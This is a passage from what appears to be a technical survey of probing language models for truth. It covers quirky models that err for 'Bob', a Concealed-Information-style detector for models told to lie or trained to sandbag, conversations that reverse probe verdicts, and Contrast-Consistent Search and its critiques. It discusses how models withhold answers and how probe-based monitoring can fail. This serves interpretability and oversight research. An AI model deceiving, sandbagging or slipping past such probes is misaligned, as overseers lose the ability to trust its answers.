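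A low cosine between directions can be harmless if they differ only where activations hardly vary, as Ying and colleagues showed. But the differences did affect Noël's results. Noël measured how well each of the 36 directions separated test prompts from ordinary ones in four Qwen models of different sizes. Separation improved with model size for 21 directions and worsened for 15, so the wording of the prompts could determine whether larger models appeared more aware of being tested.

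Noël's study bears on truth directions by inference. It did not measure them, but researchers often build them in the same way. In Noël's experiment, the framings define the two classes, so anything peculiar to a framing becomes part of the direction. For truth directions, however, the true and false statements usually have the same prompt around them, and whatever the prompt adds equally to both disappears in the subtraction. The prompt can change a truth direction only by changing how the model processes the statements, as the instructions in Poulis and colleagues' experiments did. The 27.3% figure therefore does not estimate how much truth directions have in common, and their actual share may well be higher. Noël's experiment does show that stability across examples is weak evidence of stability across prompts.

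### Models trained to err for one speaker

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tests whether fixed probes still work when the speaker changes. The team trained eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve sets of two-answer questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contains "Bob".

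Bob's errors follow a rule for each dataset. On addition problems, he accepts a sum if it equals the correct one with its first digit raised by one, so he accepts 12 + 15 = 37. When a question asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he answers according to whether it lies east of the prime meridian. When it asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, his answer depends only on whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never".

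The team trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. For Alice, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so training can't determine which of them the probe learns. For Bob they often differ. The team reported the share of the performance gap that a probe recovered:

(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the score of one trained to predict the correct answers in Alice's contexts. All scores are AUROCs measured against the correct answers. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.89. The best method, a linear probe that reads the activations for both possible answers to each question, recovered 89% of the gap between them, reaching about 0.85.

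In a harder test, the team trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, to imitate a situation in which people can check easy answers but not hard ones. The same method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79. A new probe trained on the correct answers to Bob's hard questions reached 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. The activations therefore still contained the information, and the original probe fell short because its direction did not carry over perfectly.

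These results depend on the layer. Probes on middle layers mostly continued to give the correct answer for Bob, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The team therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe's advantage over guessing was at least 95% of the best layer's. For example, if the best AUROC on Alice's questions is 0.90, they would use the first layer to reach 0.88. The rule needs no labels for Bob's questions, so researchers could also apply it where nobody knows the correct answers.

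For addition, the model might represent the correct answer only because it uses that answer to produce Bob's error, since Bob's rule starts from the correct sum. His rules for hemispheres and for pairs of sentences don't require the correct answer, yet the best method still recovered 91% and 98% of the gap on those tasks. The hemisphere prompts also asked what Bob thinks, as in "Does Bob think that Lima is in the Northern hemisphere?" Bob's answer is therefore a correct report of his opinion, but the probe still tended to identify the city's actual hemisphere.

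A more serious alternative explanation is that the light training left the models' ordinary computation in place and only overrode its result near the output. The main experiments used LoRA, which changes the weights in a restricted way. When the team updated all the weights instead, the share recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 76% to 69%, so most of the effect doesn't depend on LoRA. However, a model that had made Bob's errors since the start of its training might have no separate correct answer to find.

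The team also trained probes to predict Bob's answers in his own contexts. In Alice's contexts, these probes did not just track the model's correct output, which suggests that Bob's answers were readable there too. A model can thus have more than one truth-like feature at once. But some of Bob's rules are so simple that a probe could apply them directly to the text, even if the model did not represent Bob's opinion.

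Changes in wording did little harm to the labelled probes. In Mistral-7B, five labelled methods recovered an average of 76% of the gap with one question format and 74% with a mixture of ten or more, while unlabelled methods lost almost all of their recovery with the mixture. The mixed formats were fluent English, so this result is compatible with Haller and colleagues' finding that garbled text reduces separability.

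Probes on the quirky models can also help detect that a setting has changed. The team recorded the outputs of probes from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far a new example's pattern of outputs lay from the usual ones. For the best probes, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. The name "Bob" can't explain the whole result, because with ordinary linear probes the AUROC was only 0.78 to 0.85 on the three datasets where the models behaved similarly for both names, and at least 0.94 on the others.

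All these tests assume that the model uses the truth on questions people can check, but the team points out that it might not. If the model instead relied on something like the human simulator from the SmartVault example, changing the name in the prompt wouldn't reveal this.

### Answers that a model withholds

The quirky models learned Bob's errors in training. A model may also give a wrong answer because the prompt tells it to deceive, or because it has learned to underperform deliberately on a test (sandbagging). *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test, a technique from criminal investigation, to detect these two cases. In the original test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one.

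Dingeto gives a model a multiple-choice question and reads the activation at the last token of each option. To compute a direction, Dingeto takes questions that the model answers correctly when it has no incentive to hide the answer, subtracts the average activation of the wrong options from that of the correct one for each question, and averages the differences. On a new question, Dingeto takes the option with the largest projection onto this direction to be the one the model recognises as correct. If the projections are 0.2, 1.4, −0.3 and 0.1 and the model chooses the third option, Dingeto would infer that it recognised the second as correct.

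Dingeto describes the method as reference-free because it needs neither a second, honest model nor a separate collection of true statements. It still uses labels, since someone has to know which of the model's answers are correct, but it needs very few. For one model, ten questions gave 82% accuracy, and 160 gave no clear improvement.

Dingeto first told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method identified the withheld answer in 70% to 87% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions that the models could not answer, it picked the correct option only 28% to 40% of the time. It also found 85% of the withheld answers in a model that Dingeto had trained to sandbag, and 93% and 90% in two models that other researchers had built to hide what they knew. None of these models had been trained to evade the method.

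When a model lies about a question with two options, the correct answer is always the one it doesn't give, so a probe might find the truth by reading the model's output and reversing it. One such probe was 98.5% accurate, but its accuracy fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on lies. The recognition method passed the same test. Reversing the output reveals less when there are four options, because ruling out one wrong answer leaves three.

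Unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove knowledge, provides another check. After Dingeto used it to remove a model's knowledge of hazardous subjects, the method's accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never been able to answer. The method seems to depend on what the model knows, because unlearning should have made little difference if the method only picked the most plausible wording.

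Dingeto also tested whether the model uses this direction. Adding it to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The direction therefore has some influence on the answer, though in most cases adding it did not make the model choose the wrong option. As in the quirky models, the signal was strongest in the middle of the network. In Gemma-2-9B, it peaked at layer 24 of 43 and had nearly disappeared by the last layers.

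A probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to belief. In Gemma-3, a few of the numbers in each activation are so large that they dominate the rest. When Dingeto rescaled the numbers, the share of withheld answers that the method identified rose from 38.9% to 73.5%. This may also explain why Haller and colleagues found that the linear probes' slopes for Gemma-3 were almost exactly zero. The slope is flat if a probe is robust, but also if it performs no better than chance from the start.

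When a model is instructed to deceive, computing the correct answer helps it avoid giving that answer. The results therefore show that a probe can find the correct answer when a model is lying. They are weaker evidence that a probe can do so when the model speaks as someone who sincerely believes something false, because playing that role doesn't require computing the correct answer.

### Conversations that reverse a verdict

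Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied speakers of this sort in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, each answered once with "Yes" and once with "No", and read the activation at the answer. They trained the probe on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then placed a conversation before the questions and applied the same probe after each exchange, both to other generic questions and to questions about the conversation's topic.

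They summarise the results as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

where φ is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability, and the sum runs over all questions in the set. If the correct answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the question contributes 3. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1, it contributes −2. A negative margin for the set means that the probe has, on the whole, reversed its verdicts.

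In a first experiment, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer, then gave two examples. This made the probe's margin on generic questions negative. The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. For the main experiments, they therefore trained the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, always labelling the factually correct answer as true.

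They then replayed two conversations written by other sources, as if Gemma had produced the assistant's side. In one, already published, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the assistant starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. In both, the margin for generic questions about basic science stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, meaning that the probe's classifications on that topic had reversed.

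The model's own answers changed in a similar way, as its accuracy shows:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the talk about consciousness | After the talk about chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

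The answers treated as correct for consciousness are open to dispute, since they assume that the model has no subjective experience. The claims about chakras are less ambiguous, and the reversal was complete for them.

The reversal appeared at the first layer where a probe could reliably separate true from false, about a third of the way through the network, and persisted in the later layers, so choosing an earlier layer would not have prevented it. The verdicts also reversed in much the same way when, instead of replaying someone else's text, the team held the conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close as possible to the original.

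The effect was similar but weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma. A 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, perhaps because it processes long conversations less well. Qwen3 14B, a model from another family, also reversed on opposite day, but it was too inaccurate on the questions about consciousness for the team to test it on the longer conversations.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried CCS. In 70 of 100 runs, it found a direction that was at least 90% accurate on generic questions asked without a preceding conversation. After the long conversations, these directions often did worse than chance, even on the generic questions that the labelled probe still classified well.

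### Changed belief, role-play or fit with the context

One explanation is that the conversation changed what the model believes. Its activations and answers changed together, as they should if the model uses a belief to produce its outputs. Another is that the model was playing a role and representing the view of the character. The direction might also track whichever answer fits the context, which would make it a poor measure of belief from the start. These explanations make different predictions for the two kinds of context:

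| What the direction represents | Generic facts on opposite day | The topic after a role-play |
|---|---|---|
| The answer the model should give next | Reversed | Reversed |
| What the current speaker holds to be true | Correct | Reversed |
| The model's own belief, if it has not changed | Correct | Correct |
| The model's own belief, if the conversation changed it | Correct | Reversed |

Training on opposite-day prompts was meant to keep the probe from tracking the expected answer, but it can't keep the probe from tracking what the speaker believes. Someone playing opposite day still knows that the sun is larger than the Earth, while a character who believes in chakras means what they say. A direction that tracks the speaker's beliefs would therefore pass the control and still reverse after the role-play, as the probe did.

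Other experiments suggest that the probe tracks the current speaker's view rather than a change in the model's own belief. In one scripted dialogue, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the probe's verdicts switched with each change of speaker. If the probe were tracking the model's own belief, that belief would have to change with every message. In another experiment, the team added an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation in which the user asks for a review and the assistant criticises its earlier claims. The margin moved much of the way back but did not become positive.

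Stories had much less effect. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin for questions about it, and a story about a conscious language model also named Gemma changed the margin only somewhat. Reading false claims is therefore not enough to produce a full reversal. It seems to matter that the assistant has made the claims itself, which is consistent with the model role-playing. It is also consistent with the model changing its beliefs only when it takes a claim to be sincere, but that does not easily explain the result of the alternating argument.

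Lampinen and colleagues prefer the role-play explanation, though they have not found the mechanism and tested only a few conversations. If they are right, a probe that separates true from false in ordinary prompts may be detecting what the model's current role holds to be true. An ordinary assistant mostly holds true views, so this feature would give almost the same answers as one for truth itself until the model took on another role. This would be a serious problem for monitoring, because the probe would classify the false claims about chakras as true while the model was making them.

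The quirky models show that a probe can still read the correct answer while the model speaks for someone who is wrong. The position of the activation doesn't explain why the result for Gemma was different, since the best probe for the quirky models also read the answer token. But the quirky models learned their errors through extra training on simple rules, whereas Gemma could build up a character over a long conversation. The two studies also used different models, so it is unclear which of these differences matters.

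A negative margin also doesn't show that Gemma no longer represented the original verdict. The probe's training included opposite day but no role-play, so it didn't favour a direction that ignores the character's opinions. Researchers could train a probe on many role-plays, using the correct answers about each topic as labels, and test it on new characters and topics. If the probe still identified the correct answers, the model would be representing them alongside the character's view, as the quirky models appear to represent both Alice's answers and Bob's.

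## Searching without labels for a direction that respects negation

Probes trained on labels can detect the view of whatever character a model is playing. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) replaces the labels with pairs of opposite answers, and later experiments suggest that the pairing matters more than the loss function.

### From a contrast pair to an answer

Burns and colleagues start with a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". These two texts form a contrast pair. One is true and the other is false, but the researchers don't need to know which. For film reviews, the two answers might be "Positive" and "Negative". The researchers run the model on both texts and record its activation at the last token of each.

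The two activations differ in whether the answer is true, but also in the word at the end. Without a correction, CCS could simply find the ending, which differs in every pair. The team therefore subtracts the average activation for each ending. Suppose that one entry of the activation is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", plus 1 if the answer is true and minus 1 if it is false:

| Answer | Original value | Average for that ending | Value after subtraction |
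|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, true | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Yes, false | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| No, true | −4 | −5 | 1 |
| No, false | −6 | −5 | −1 |

Only truth remains. This works cleanly here because "Yes" is correct for half of the questions and the entry records the ending without errors.

A linear probe, p = σ(θ·h + b), then turns each corrected activation h into a probability that the answer is true. Call these probabilities p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the average of this loss over all pairs:

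L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is the squared difference between one and the sum of the two probabilities, so it is zero when they add up to one. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller probability, which is low only if the probe firmly rejects at least one answer.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
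| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe could get a perfect score on the consistency loss alone by giving every answer 0.5, or on the confidence loss alone by giving every answer 0. The sum of the two losses is zero only if one answer in each pair gets 1 and the other gets 0.

To answer a question, Burns and colleagues average the two estimates of the probability that "Yes" is correct, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". Swapping the two probabilities changes the average to 0.15 but leaves the loss at 0.05, so the loss can't be used to tell which end of the direction means "true". They computed the accuracy for both possibilities on each test set and reported the higher one, which uses one bit of information from the labels. They suggest that statements joined by "and"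 or "or" could identify the "true" end without labels.

### The results of 2022

The team tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting articles by topic, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, choosing the more plausible ending of a story, and answering questions about a passage. Each dataset had up to 1,000 questions, with each answer correct equally often. The team used about nine wordings of the prompt for each dataset. They ran each search from ten random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest loss.

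One model, T0, had already trained on nine of the ten datasets, so the averages leave it out. The accuracies for the others, in percent, were:

| Model | Model's own answers, calibrated | CCS | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

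"Calibrated" means the team moved the threshold so that each model gave both answers equally often. More than half of the average gain came from T5. For the other four models, CCS was ahead by less than two percentage points on average.

The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt. Its standard deviation across wordings was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated answers. Part of this improvement may come from training each probe on all the wordings of a dataset together.

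Misleading prompts made UnifiedQA's own answers less accurate but did not harm CCS, whose accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. These prompts put absurd answers before the question, such as 42 for the square root of a banana. The result seems to show that the model kept its knowledge while giving false answers, but the prefix may have lowered its accuracy merely because it was unfamiliar text. Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. Still, there is some evidence that UnifiedQA imitated the absurd answers, since several of them were numbers and numbers became more likely as its answers to questions about film reviews.

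The result also depends on which part of UnifiedQA the probe is applied to. The figures above come from the encoder, the part that processes the input. In the decoder, which produces the answer, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with the misleading prefix. The last layers of a network may therefore be a poor place to look for knowledge that differs from its output.

Another experiment tested more directly whether CCS just recovers the answer the model is about to output. It used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and put the label "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, before the text of an Amazon review. The model's output at the end of such a prompt should contain little information about whether the label was right. Answers based on this output were 71.6% accurate, while CCS reached 93.7%.

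Probes also transferred between tasks. Those trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly higher than the average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. CCS had therefore learned more than which label was common in one dataset. However, the team chose the better sign separately for each test set, so the result doesn't show that the same end of the direction means "true" in every task.

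CCS often needed few examples and sometimes worked with a single contrast pair, though results with one pair varied widely between datasets. A direction found from so little data must account for much of the difference within pairs. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is often salient in the models' activations.

### How much the consistency loss contributes

Emmons compared CCS with simpler methods, including one that takes the top principal component of the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations. This method has no consistency loss, but its accuracy was 70.1%, only 1.1 points below CCS, so Emmons credits the contrast pairs with almost all of the performance.

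EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that the simpler method still favours negation consistency indirectly. Let a and b be the projections of a pair's "Yes" and "No" activations onto a direction. The method maximises the variance of their difference:

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is negative if b tends to be low when a is high. The method therefore favours directions along which the answers vary a lot and tend to have opposite values. So its success shows that researchers don't need CCS's particular loss, though they may still need consistency.

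The variance terms can also outweigh the covariance, as in this invented example:

| Direction | Var(a) + Var(b) | Cov(a, b) | Var(a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Length of the question | 20 | 7 | 6 |

The top principal component would be the length of the question because length varies so much overall, even though it tends to have similar values for both answers. A method that looked only for the most negative covariance would find truth instead.

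Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, made this balance adjustable. Their loss rewards distance between the two answers and penalises pairs whose midpoint is far from zero:

L = −(1 − λ) · mean of (a − b)² + λ · mean of (a + b)²

Here λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Because the averages of a and b are zero after the subtraction, the loss equals

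2 Cov(a, b) − (1 − 2λ)[Var(a) + Var(b)]

At λ = 0, minimising it gives the top principal component. At λ = ½, the variances drop out and only the covariance counts.

Fry and colleagues first tuned λ to make the directions resemble those from CCS, and reached an average cosine of 0.63. Separate CCS runs averaged 0.78 with each other, so the new loss seems to capture much of the CCS objective. They then tuned λ for accuracy using labels, so this version isn't fully unsupervised. Across five datasets, it averaged 75.6%, compared with 71.1% for CCS, 73.1% for the top principal component and 63.9% for random directions. The principal component needed no tuning and still did slightly better than CCS. Like Emmons, Fry and colleagues attribute the success of CCS mainly to the contrast pairs.

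They also show that CCS can answer correctly without separating true from false statements. It answers "Yes" whenever p⁺ is greater than p⁻, so only the order within a pair matters. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the answer is "Yes", even though the probe rates both answers as probably true. The probe's outputs are also unreliable measures of confidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the probe for UnifiedQA's encoder gave far more confident outputs than the probe for its decoder, but it was only 52.3% accurate, compared with 97.8% for the decoder's probe.

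Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each part of the loss in turn. They used Llama-2-7B and a symmetric confidence loss, which is low if either probability is close to 0 or 1. These are the average accuracies in percent over 30 random starts:

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 100 | 100 | 66 |
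| Spanish translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to stop probes from giving every answer 0.5, but it contributes much more than that. When Schouten and Bloem prevented the 0.5 answers in other ways, the consistency loss alone still did poorly. They found that the confidence loss also pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot.

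Two invented directions show why this helps. Along the first, both answers to a question have a projection of 0.01, which gives each a probability of 0.5025. The probe hardly distinguishes the answers, yet the consistency loss is only 0.000025. Along the second, the projections are 3 and −2.5, which give probabilities of 0.953 and 0.076. This direction separates the answers well, but its consistency loss is 0.0008, over 30 times higher. Minimizing the consistency loss alone would therefore favor the first direction.

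Schouten and Bloem argue that a search should instead measure consistency relative to how much the activations vary. One of their methods finds the most negative covariance, which is the same as setting λ to ½ in Fry and colleagues' loss. A standard matrix calculation gives the solution directly, without random starts. This method had almost the same accuracy as CCS on datasets where CCS was reliable.

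Schouten and Bloem also read activations at the full stop after the answer, where the answer is less prominent. The top principal component sometimes failed there. For statements about cities, it was 51% accurate, while the covariance method was 99% accurate. Truth was still salient, since the second principal component was 97% accurate. The top component was also much less accurate than the covariance method on Amazon reviews (53% versus 93%) and comparisons of numbers (56% versus 93%).

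On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, the strongest direction found by the covariance method tracked sentiment rather than plausibility, and it was no better than chance at identifying the plausible choice. The next strongest was 70% accurate. In one item, a man cuts into a queue, and the choices for what happened next are "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him", which differ in sentiment as well as plausibility. Sentiment satisfies negation consistency on this dataset because one choice is usually more pleasant than the other, so a stricter consistency requirement would not have excluded it.

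### Many directions with similar accuracy

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested how special the direction that CCS finds is. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate. A single CCS probe trained on all these datasets did about as well as a separate probe for each. This supports the claim that CCS finds something the tasks have in common.

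But random directions also did surprisingly well, averaging about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, partly because the choice of sign prevents any direction from scoring below 50%. In a reply to the post, Burns noted that CCS was still far ahead, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy reduces the error rate from 25% to 5%. He also took the success of random directions as further evidence that truth is salient, though he doubted that they would do so well on most models and datasets.

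Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. For UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. He concluded that there are many truth-like features and that choosing the right one would take at least 20 bits, far more than the 1 to 3 that Burns had in mind.

Burns replied that he had not claimed the direction was unique, and asked whether the 20 directions give different answers. Perpendicular directions can detect the same feature. Suppose the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations is (1, 1) when "Yes" is correct and (−1, −1) when "No" is correct. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both classify every question correctly. Removing (1, 1) would leave (0, 0) in both cases, so neither direction could tell them apart.

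In another experiment that resembles this example, Roger removed the direction between the average activations of true and false statements, and the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes fell to about 50%. The many directions may therefore each capture part of a single feature. Two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% must also agree on at least 83% of the questions, because they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether they would agree on questions that people can't answer, where the choice between them would matter.

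Roger also found that CCS probes often fail to satisfy negation consistency on questions outside the training set. A probe that gives every answer a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, and the CCS loss on these new questions was sometimes higher. The probes had overfitted, and often confidently rated both answers true or both false. Their accuracy stayed high because the correct answer usually still scored higher, which makes their success harder to attribute to negation consistency. Burns considered the difference between training and test questions less important for an unlabelled method, since researchers can include the questions they care about in the search.

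In GPT-J, adding a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer greatly reduced the accuracy of CCS at the last layer, but not that of a labelled probe. Reading the activations eight layers earlier made CCS more robust. Roger suggests that the last layers keep mainly what is useful for predicting the next token, which may have little to do with the truth of the preceding statement. The labelled probe's success shows that the last layer still contained the information, but CCS no longer picked it out.

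### Adding agreement between paraphrases

In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere developed a successor to CCS called VINC, for "variance, invariance, negative covariance". VINC adds the requirement that a statement and its paraphrases should receive about the same score. For example, one direction might give "Madrid is in Spain" and "Spain contains Madrid" scores of 1.1 and 0.9, which have a variance of 0.01. Another might give them 3 and −1, with a variance of 4. The new requirement favours the first direction.

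The method writes each question in several ways and looks for the direction w, of length 1, that maximises wᵀAw, where

A = αA_var + βA_inv + γA_cons + δA_sup

Each part is a matrix that measures one property of a direction:

- A_var measures how much the "Yes" and "No" activations vary between questions, after averaging over paraphrases.
- A_inv is minus the average variation among paraphrases of the same answer.
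- A_cons is high when the "Yes" and "No" activations have negative covariance.
- A_sup is optional and uses labels. It measures the distance between the average activations of true and false statements.

The weights α, β, γ and δ set the importance of each property. When α and γ are equal and the other weights are zero, the method finds the top principal component of the pair differences. When only γ is nonzero, it is Schouten and Bloem's covariance method. The version with labels is called VINC-S.

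CCS has to search for its direction by trial and error, but VINC's can be computed exactly. The direction w that maximizes wᵀAw must satisfy Aw = cw for some number c. This makes w an eigenvector of A, a vector that A only rescales, and c is its eigenvalue. Since w has length 1, wᵀAw equals c, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 2 and −5, the solution is the eigenvector for 2. But −w gives the same value as w, so VINC has the same sign problem as CCS, and the team used labels to choose between w and −w.

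EleutherAI tested the method on the models from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, which make errors when the prompt contains "Bob". The team trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.648 across all layers, compared with 0.611 for the top principal component and 0.63 for a labelled probe that used only the difference between the class averages. These averages include layers where any probe would do poorly. At the layers that paper recommends, almost every version worked well as long as it included the variance term.

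EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly, and labels were no more useful than the variance term. Across all layers, the term for negation consistency reduced performance, although Schouten and Bloem's similar method matched CCS. However, Schouten and Bloem tested directions on the same kind of questions they had used to find them, while EleutherAI changed both the speaker and the difficulty. EleutherAI also read activations at an answer token that the quirky models' extra training had not included, which may have affected the results.

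Even if invariance had worked better, it would not have distinguished a model's belief from a person's opinion. What people think about Madrid hardly depends on whether the sentence starts with "Madrid" or "Spain". Invariance can exclude directions that depend on wording, but it usually wouldn't exclude other truth-like features.

### When another feature is more salient

Balanced datasets help CCS in a way that would be hard to reproduce without labels. Suppose a share q of the "Yes" answers are true, and an entry gains 1 if its answer is true and −1 if it is false. After subtracting the average, the variance due to truth is 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when half of the answers are true but only 0.04 when 99% are. When all of them are true, the subtraction removes the effect of truth completely. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (Angsten and Hays,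 2023) points out that all the original experiments used balanced data, so the method may have depended on knowing the labels.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with proposed solutions to school mathematics problems. Compared with training on a balanced set, CCS and the top principal component did much worse when every training solution was correct, but as well or better when every one was wrong. The subtraction should have removed truth in both cases, so the formula does not fully explain the results. One possible explanation is that the model treats some of the wrong solutions as correct, so its own judgement still varies within the set.

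The team also tried to detect malicious computer commands after training on sets in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. None of the methods that used these sets had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled statements about which number is larger reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 with the 8B model. Labels from an easy, unrelated task can therefore be more useful than an unlabelled search on the task itself, but this depends on the model.

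Even in a balanced dataset, truth may not be the most salient difference. Canavan and colleagues tested this with political claims labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, CCS and the top principal component mostly found it. When the prompt asked whether the claims were accurate, their answers still matched leaning better than accuracy. On comments from a news site, they tended to detect toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual content. Probes trained on easy labelled questions made similar errors. Combining CCS with labels from an easier task, or combining many directions, helped only partly.

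CCS is also overconfident about questions without a factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with claims about what government ought to do. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics solutions and intermediate scores to the political claims. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics, where 50% means that scores varied equally for both kinds of question. No method without labels for the task reached 60%. The confidence loss makes this problem likely for CCS, because a pair of probabilities at 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 no matter how uncertain the model is.

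This overconfidence also weakens Burns's proposal to discard the feature that stays near 50% on questions that no person can answer. If training pushes every feature towards confident outputs, a probe for human opinion may give outputs as confident as those of a probe for the model's belief. Fry and colleagues' results on BoolQ point to the same difficulty, since the more confident probe performed no better than chance.

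The success of unlabelled methods is therefore better evidence about how strongly a model represents a feature than about whether that feature is the model's belief. On many datasets, correctness is one of the largest differences within contrast pairs, and a search can find it from the activations alone. But if the model represents a well-informed person's opinion more strongly than its own belief, a search that favours large differences will tend to find that opinion first.

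## Proofs about what consistency can single out

Burns and colleagues based CCS on the claim that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any way of answering a set of yes-or-no questions, however arbitrary, can have the best possible CCS loss. Adding rules for words such as "and" excludes most arbitrary answers, but no rule of logic can exclude the opinions of someone who is consistent but wrong.

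### Any set of answers can have zero loss

The CCS loss is zero when a probe gives one answer to each question a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. To prove their first theorem, Farquhar and colleagues take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. They define a probe that gives "Yes" the probability h and "No" the probability 1 − h. These add up to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can do better. The probe's estimate that "Yes" is correct is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is

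½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h

The probe therefore answers "Yes" to exactly those questions that have the feature. Suppose that h is 1 when a question mentions a city:

| Question | h | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Madrid in Spain? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Is Madrid in Peru? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Is seven odd? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |

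The loss is perfect, although two of the three answers are wrong.

A real probe never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers imperfect probes. It uses a slightly different confidence loss. The original one rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1, so a probe that had to give every answer the same probability would choose 0.4 rather than 0.5. The symmetrised version is

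min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

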